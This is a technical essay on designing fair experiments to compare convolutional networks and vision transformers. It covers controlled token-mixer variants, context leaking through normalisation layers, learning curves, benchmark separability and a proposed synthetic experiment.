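Even when tests on the data suggest that convolution suits a dataset, a particular CNN may have beaten a particular ViT on it for other reasons. Two networks taken from different papers usually differ in size, token size, augmentation and pretraining, and one may have been tuned more carefully. If the test set contains near-copies of training samples, the better score may just reflect more memorisation. Any of these differences can affect the result more than an architectural assumption does. For example, changing only the training recipe raised one small ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 15 points.

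Patch size alone can decide a comparison between a CNN and a ViT. Hooper and Xue (2025), in *A Study on Context Length and Efficient Transformers for Biomedical Image Analysis*, trained ViTs with patches 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide on six tasks, tuning the learning rate for each experiment. On every task, the smallest patches that fitted into memory gave the best result. A CNN that processes individual pixels may therefore beat a ViT with 32-pixel patches because it receives more detail, regardless of its spatial assumptions.

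One way to control the comparison is to use either attention or convolution in an otherwise identical network. *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (2021) describes the transformer as a general architecture with one exchangeable part, the token mixer, which passes information between positions. The token mixer can be attention or convolution, while the rest of the architecture, including the small network that processes each token separately, stays the same.

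The choice of frame also affects the ranking of token mixers. *UniNeXt* (2023) tested convolution, local attention and global attention in one improved frame. All became more accurate, the gaps between them shrank and their order changed. But that frame contains three convolutional modules, so every version had some locality and weight sharing whatever its token mixer. To test those assumptions, a frame must have no spatial convolutions outside the token mixer.

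### Changing one property at a time

In one dimension, all these token mixers compute the output at position $i$ as a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Convolutional networks (CNNs), locally connected networks (LCNs) and attention differ in what determines $W_{ij}$. In the notation of *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021), the weights are $w_{i-j}$ in a CNN and $w_{ij}$ in an LCN. Attention computes the weights from the input.

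The sequence below starts from a CNN with 3 by 3 filters and downsampling. Each variant has a partner that differs from it in one property.

| Variant | Partner | What changes | Assumption tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN without weight sharing (LCN) | Starting CNN | Separate filters at each position | A pattern means the same thing everywhere |
| Larger filters | Starting CNN | Filters 7 or 15 pixels wide | The relevant neighbourhood is small |
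| No downsampling | Starting CNN | Resolution stays constant | Exact positions can be given up step by step |
| Windowed attention | CNN without downsampling, with filters as wide as the window | Weights depend on content | The same weights suit every input |
| Global attention | Windowed attention | Every token can draw on every other | A layer can ignore distant positions |

Removing weight sharing from a convolutional network (CNN) gives a locally connected network (LCN), which has many more weights for the same number of channels. Matching the two by channels is better here than matching them by weights, because an LCN with as few weights as the CNN would be narrower, and the networks would then differ in width as well as weight sharing. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) compared convolutional, locally connected and fully connected versions of a deep and a shallow network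 on three datasets. Removing locality from the LCN reduced accuracy much more than removing weight sharing from the CNN.

*Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (2020) tests an intermediate variant in which each position has its own mixture of a few shared filters. It reports that partly relaxing weight sharing suits image datasets better than full sharing or none. A CNN can therefore beat an LCN even if full weight sharing is too strict for the data.

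Removing downsampling also shrinks the receptive field. Dilated filters can restore it. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy could come from the lost context.

A comparison between windowed attention and convolution needs to give both equal neighbourhoods. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) uses a 7 by 7 convolution that filters each channel separately, with learned projections before and after it, in the same block design as the other token mixers. Standard attention windows don't overlap, so neighbouring tokens on opposite sides of a border can't interact in that layer. Swin reduces this problem by shifting the windows in alternate layers, as Ligensa and colleagues explain. A window centred on each token matches a convolution more closely. *LiSA* (Dastani, Shakeri and colleagues, 2026) combines such a window, 3 tokens wide, with global attention, and uses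 a learned number to set the balance between them.

### Replacing a block with an identity

Another way to measure what a block contributes is to replace it with an identity function, as Wald and colleagues did in nine medical networks. This works directly only if the block's input and output have the same shape. UTNet, one of the nine, uses attention to merge two streams of different resolution, so an identity function would have discarded one stream. Wald and colleagues instead matched the streams' shapes with a 1×1×1 convolution and interpolation, then added them.

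Wald and colleagues replaced whole transformer blocks, so a loss of accuracy could also come from the other layers in those blocks. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) replaces only the token mixer. It also tests random mixing, which combines tokens using a fixed random matrix. If attention did no better than random mixing in the same layers, learning which tokens to combine would have added nothing.

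The experimenter can remove a block from a trained network and test the network immediately, or retrain the reduced network from scratch. Removing the block at test time measures how much the trained network relies on it. This usually lowers accuracy more than retraining does, because the remaining layers learned to work with the block's output. Retraining measures whether the rest of the architecture can learn the task without the block, which is what matters when choosing an architecture. Wald and colleagues retrained each version of a design with three random seeds.

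### Context that arrives through normalisation

Most networks contain normalisation layers, which can ruin a test of locality. Such a layer rescales each value $x_t$ using the mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$ of a set $S$ of values:

$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t - \mu_S}{\sigma_S} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. In a transformer, $S$ normally contains only the values of one token. In instance and group normalisation, two common choices for CNNs, $S$ covers every position, so each output depends on the whole input however small the filters are.

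In *Spooky Action at a Distance*, Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a one-dimensional CNN to predict each number's position in a sequence of 600 random numbers. The receptive field reached 64 positions to each side, so only units near the ends could detect a border. Without normalisation, the CNN predicted the middle position for all numbers farther from the ends. With instance normalisation, its average predictions rose steadily along the whole sequence.

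In August 2026, *Beyond receptive fields* by Tian (2026) measured how much context this path can supply. The main task was to identify which of two ancestral populations each of 4,096 positions on a simulated chromosome came from. Differentiating the formula above gives the effect of a distant input $x_s$ on $z_t$:

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_s} = -\frac{\gamma}{\sigma_S}\cdot\frac{1 + \hat x_t \hat x_s}{|S|}$$

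where $\hat x$ is the normalised value and $|S|$ is the number of values in the set. With 8 channels and 4,096 positions, $|S|$ is 32,768, so each effect is tiny. Together, however, they are as large as the effect of $x_t$ itself. Adding the same constant to every input leaves $z_t$ unchanged, so the distant effects must exactly cancel the direct one. An experimenter who changed one distant position at a time would miss them.

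Tian then removed the blocks that widen the receptive field from 9 to 2,049 positions. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Normalisation | Pools over positions at test time | Loss, removal at test time | Loss, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| Within each position | No | 43.7 | 37.4 |
| Batch | No | 46.6 | 36.9 |
| Instance | Yes | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| Group | Yes | 41.0 | 4.5 |

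The retrained network with group normalisation and a receptive field of 9 positions was getting context from the whole sequence through its normalisation layers. An experimenter who missed this could wrongly conclude from the results that distant context hardly matters. Batch normalisation also pools over positions during training, but it uses fixed averages at test time, so the network can't get distant context through it then.

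Removing blocks at test time gives the opposite error. It also removes the normalisation layers inside them, so the measured loss reflects the missing context from those layers as well as the smaller receptive field. Compared with retraining, this method overstated the loss due to the smaller receptive field 8.3-fold across all difficulty levels and 16.1-fold on real human genomes.

The path matters most when labels come in long runs, because it mainly carries the overall share of each class. Tian compared how much a wide receptive field helped with the path closed and with it open. The ratio between the two benefits fell from 8.3 to 1.3 as the average number of label changes per sequence rose from 0.3 to 10. All the sequences were one-dimensional, so the size of the effect in images is unknown.

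The check requires one extra training run, with normalisation restricted to each position. Of the two context-size tests described earlier, cropping the images is safe because the normalisation statistics then cover only the crop, but limiting the receptive field is not safe with instance or group normalisation. BagNet avoids the problem at test time because it uses batch normalisation.

### Designing a learning curve

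An architecture's assumptions should matter most when examples are few, so a comparison needs several training set sizes. A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples, say doubling from 100 to 6,400. The training sets should be nested, with the set of 200 containing the set of 100, so that consecutive points differ only in the added examples. Every network should train on the same sets.

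A given set of 100 examples may happen to suit one network, so the whole curve should be repeated with several random orders of the data and several seeds for the starting weights. Hooper and Xue calculated confidence intervals by resampling their test images, which captures uncertainty from the choice of test images but not variation between training runs. For map data, the test set should consist of whole held-out regions.

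Each network should also get the same number of tuning trials at every training set size. Mori and Weber found that the best learning rate depends on the number of training examples, so settings chosen at 6,400 examples may put one network at a disadvantage at 100. The experimenter should choose the settings using validation data and keep the test regions for the final comparison. The comparison can still be unfair if one network starts from a poor range of settings. Isensee and colleagues also warn that manual adjustment is prone to error even with equal budgets.

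A fair comparison has to give the slower network enough training. When Wald and colleagues varied the number of scans up to 1,000, they doubled the training steps per epoch so that every design could reach its best performance. In the comparison of convolutional and fully connected networks, the gap between deep and shallow networks shrank considerably when training lasted 4,000 epochs instead of 400.

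### Reading the curves

An error that falls as a power of the number of examples, $\varepsilon = a\,n^{-b}$, gives a straight line with slope $-b$ on logarithmic axes.

If two lines are parallel, one network needs a constant multiple of the other's training examples to reach the same error. For example, if $b = 0.5$ and a ViT's error is 1.5 times the CNN's, the ViT needs $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times as many examples at every size. Weight sharing can produce such a gap, as in Mori and Weber's model with independent positions, but so can a worse training method. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, changing the optimiser only shifted the transformer's curve sideways, whereas switching to a CNN changed the slope. A difference in slope is therefore better evidence that the architecture has an effect, although poor tuning at some sizes could also cause one.

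Converging error curves suggest that the ViT is learning from the data what is built into the CNN's architecture. Comparing error ratios helps check this. If the ViT's error falls from 20% to 2% and the CNN's from 10% to 1%, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one, but the ViT still makes twice as many errors. Label noise can also make the curves converge, because it adds the same unavoidable error to both models.

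If the CNN leads at first and the ViT overtakes it, the CNN's assumptions probably let it learn from fewer examples but exclude something useful, such as distant context. The curves can also cross the other way. In Mori and Weber's model with correlated positions, the CNN overtakes the LCN. This crossing happens later when the correlation is stronger, and for short training the two are roughly proportional.

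In the same model, the error of a CNN with filters wider than necessary plateaus before dropping abruptly, so a plateau is not always a limit. An experiment that stopped there would make the wide filters look incapable of learning the task.

### Can the benchmark separate the methods?

Some datasets are too noisy to rank networks, and others are so easy that every network does equally well. Isensee and colleagues check for both problems with the ratio

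$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of scores between methods}}{\text{standard deviation of one method's scores between folds}}$$

On BTCV, the collection of 30 abdominal scans, the ratio was below 1, so noise may have exceeded the differences between methods. They recommend KiTS, ACDC and the larger abdominal collection AMOS because scores there varied more between methods than between folds. On BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans, both kinds of variation were small because most networks had reached nearly the same score.

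The ratio depends on which methods the benchmark includes. The standard deviation of the published KiTS scores is 9.0 points across all 19 configurations, but 3.2 without the two weakest. A benchmark that easily separates good networks from bad ones may therefore fail to separate a good CNN from a good ViT.

For two networks, the ratio can also be too pessimistic, because some folds are harder than others for both. In this invented example, both networks use the same five folds:

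| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 80 | 84 | 78 | 86 | 82 | 82 | 3.2 |
| ViT | 78 | 82 | 77 | 83 | 80 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |

The two means have a standard deviation of 1.4, so the ratio is about 0.5. But the CNN does better on every fold, and its average lead is nearly three times the standard deviation of the differences. The folds share training data, so these differences are less independent than they look, but the evidence still favours the CNN. A low ratio is a reason to examine the paired differences and run more seeds before drawing a conclusion.

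### A proposed synthetic experiment

With artificial images, an experimenter can change the distance between informative pixels while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible with real datasets. The following experiment is a proposal, not a published study.

Each input is a 32 by 32 grid containing two square clusters, whose centres are at least 16 cells apart along the rows or the columns. A cluster of radius $r$ is $2r+1$ cells wide and shows one of two fixed patterns, P or Q, chosen independently at random. Both patterns have equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$ around the centre, so adding up the values doesn't distinguish them. The centre cell is 2 in the marked cluster and 1 in the other.

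Both tasks use the same images:

- In task A, the label is the pattern of the marked cluster, so a single cluster determines it.
- In task B, the label is whether the two clusters match, so neither cluster alone gives any information about it.

The experimenter varies the cluster radius (1, 2 or 3), the share of background cells that are zero, called the empty fraction (99%, 90% or 50%), and the number of training examples (250 to 64,000, doubling each time). The remaining background cells are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. With the starting CNN and its five variants, two tasks and five seeds, this makes 4,860 training runs before tuning, though each network can be small.

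All six networks should treat each cell as a token, normalise within each position, and be deep enough to connect any two cells. They should end by averaging over positions and applying a linear classifier. Max pooling, or a nonlinear layer after the average, could compare the clusters in the final step and so hide the differences between the token mixers.

A seventh network, a CNN with a receptive field 9 cells wide, serves as a control. No unit in it can see parts of both clusters, so its final score is a sum of separate contributions from each. If $s(\text{P},\text{Q})$ is the score when the marked cluster shows P and the other shows Q, with the positions and background fixed, then

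$$s(\text{P},\text{P}) + s(\text{Q},\text{Q}) = s(\text{P},\text{Q}) + s(\text{Q},\text{P})$$

Therefore, no threshold can have the scores of both matching pairs above it and those of both mixed pairs below it. At least one of the four equally likely combinations is misclassified, which limits accuracy on task B to 75%. If the control clearly exceeds 75%, information is leaking between distant positions. Repeating the control with instance normalisation would show whether the leak that Tian found in sequences also occurs in images.

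The hypotheses make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Locality saves examples | CNN and windowed attention need fewer examples than global attention, especially with small clusters and a full background | The advantage shrinks or reverses |
| Weight sharing saves examples | The LCN needs many more examples than the CNN, unless the clusters always appear in the same places | Same as task A |
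| Downsampling saves examples | Removing it makes little difference to rigid patterns but hurts if individual cells can shift by one | Removing it hurts more, because downsampling brings distant clusters together |
| Attention uses distant context better | No advantage for global attention | Global attention needs fewer examples than the starting CNN |
| One network is merely better tuned | That network leads | The same network leads by a similar factor, whatever the radius or empty fraction |

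Weight sharing could have a very large effect, because a cluster of radius 1 fits into the grid in 900 places and an LCN has to learn the patterns separately in each. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found no benefit from weight sharing when the pattern stays in one place, so a second set of images with fixed cluster positions would test whether the LCN itself works properly.

### From results to conclusions

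A CNN's assumptions may fit the data without being the reason it beat a ViT. An experimenter can test this by improving the ViT without making it more like a CNN, for example by running more tuning trials or using smaller tokens. Ligensa and colleagues found that transformers could outperform established models of forest height with suitable settings, including patch size. If such changes close the gap, the original ViT was badly tuned, even if shuffling the pixels confirms that the label depends on local patterns.

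| Result | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| The CNN beats the ViT, but size, tuning or token size differ | The cause is unknown |
| Tests on the data support locality, but better tuning or smaller tokens close the gap | The bias fits but the ViT was badly tuned |
| The CNN leads on a random split but not in held-out regions | The lead came from recognising places |
| The CNN beats a well-tuned LCN | Weight sharing helps |
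| The LCN matches the CNN, and both beat larger filters | Locality helps, and patterns may keep fixed positions |
| Windowed attention matches a convolution of equal width, and both beat global attention | Locality helps, but fixed filter weights are unnecessary |
| Removing attention hurts at test time but not after retraining | The network relied on attention, but the task doesn't require it |
| A small receptive field is enough only with instance or group normalisation | Distant context matters and arrives through normalisation |
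| The CNN leads with few examples and the ViT with many, both tuned at each size | The CNN's assumptions save examples but exclude something useful |
| The variation ratio is below 1 and the paired differences change sign | The benchmark can't separate the networks |
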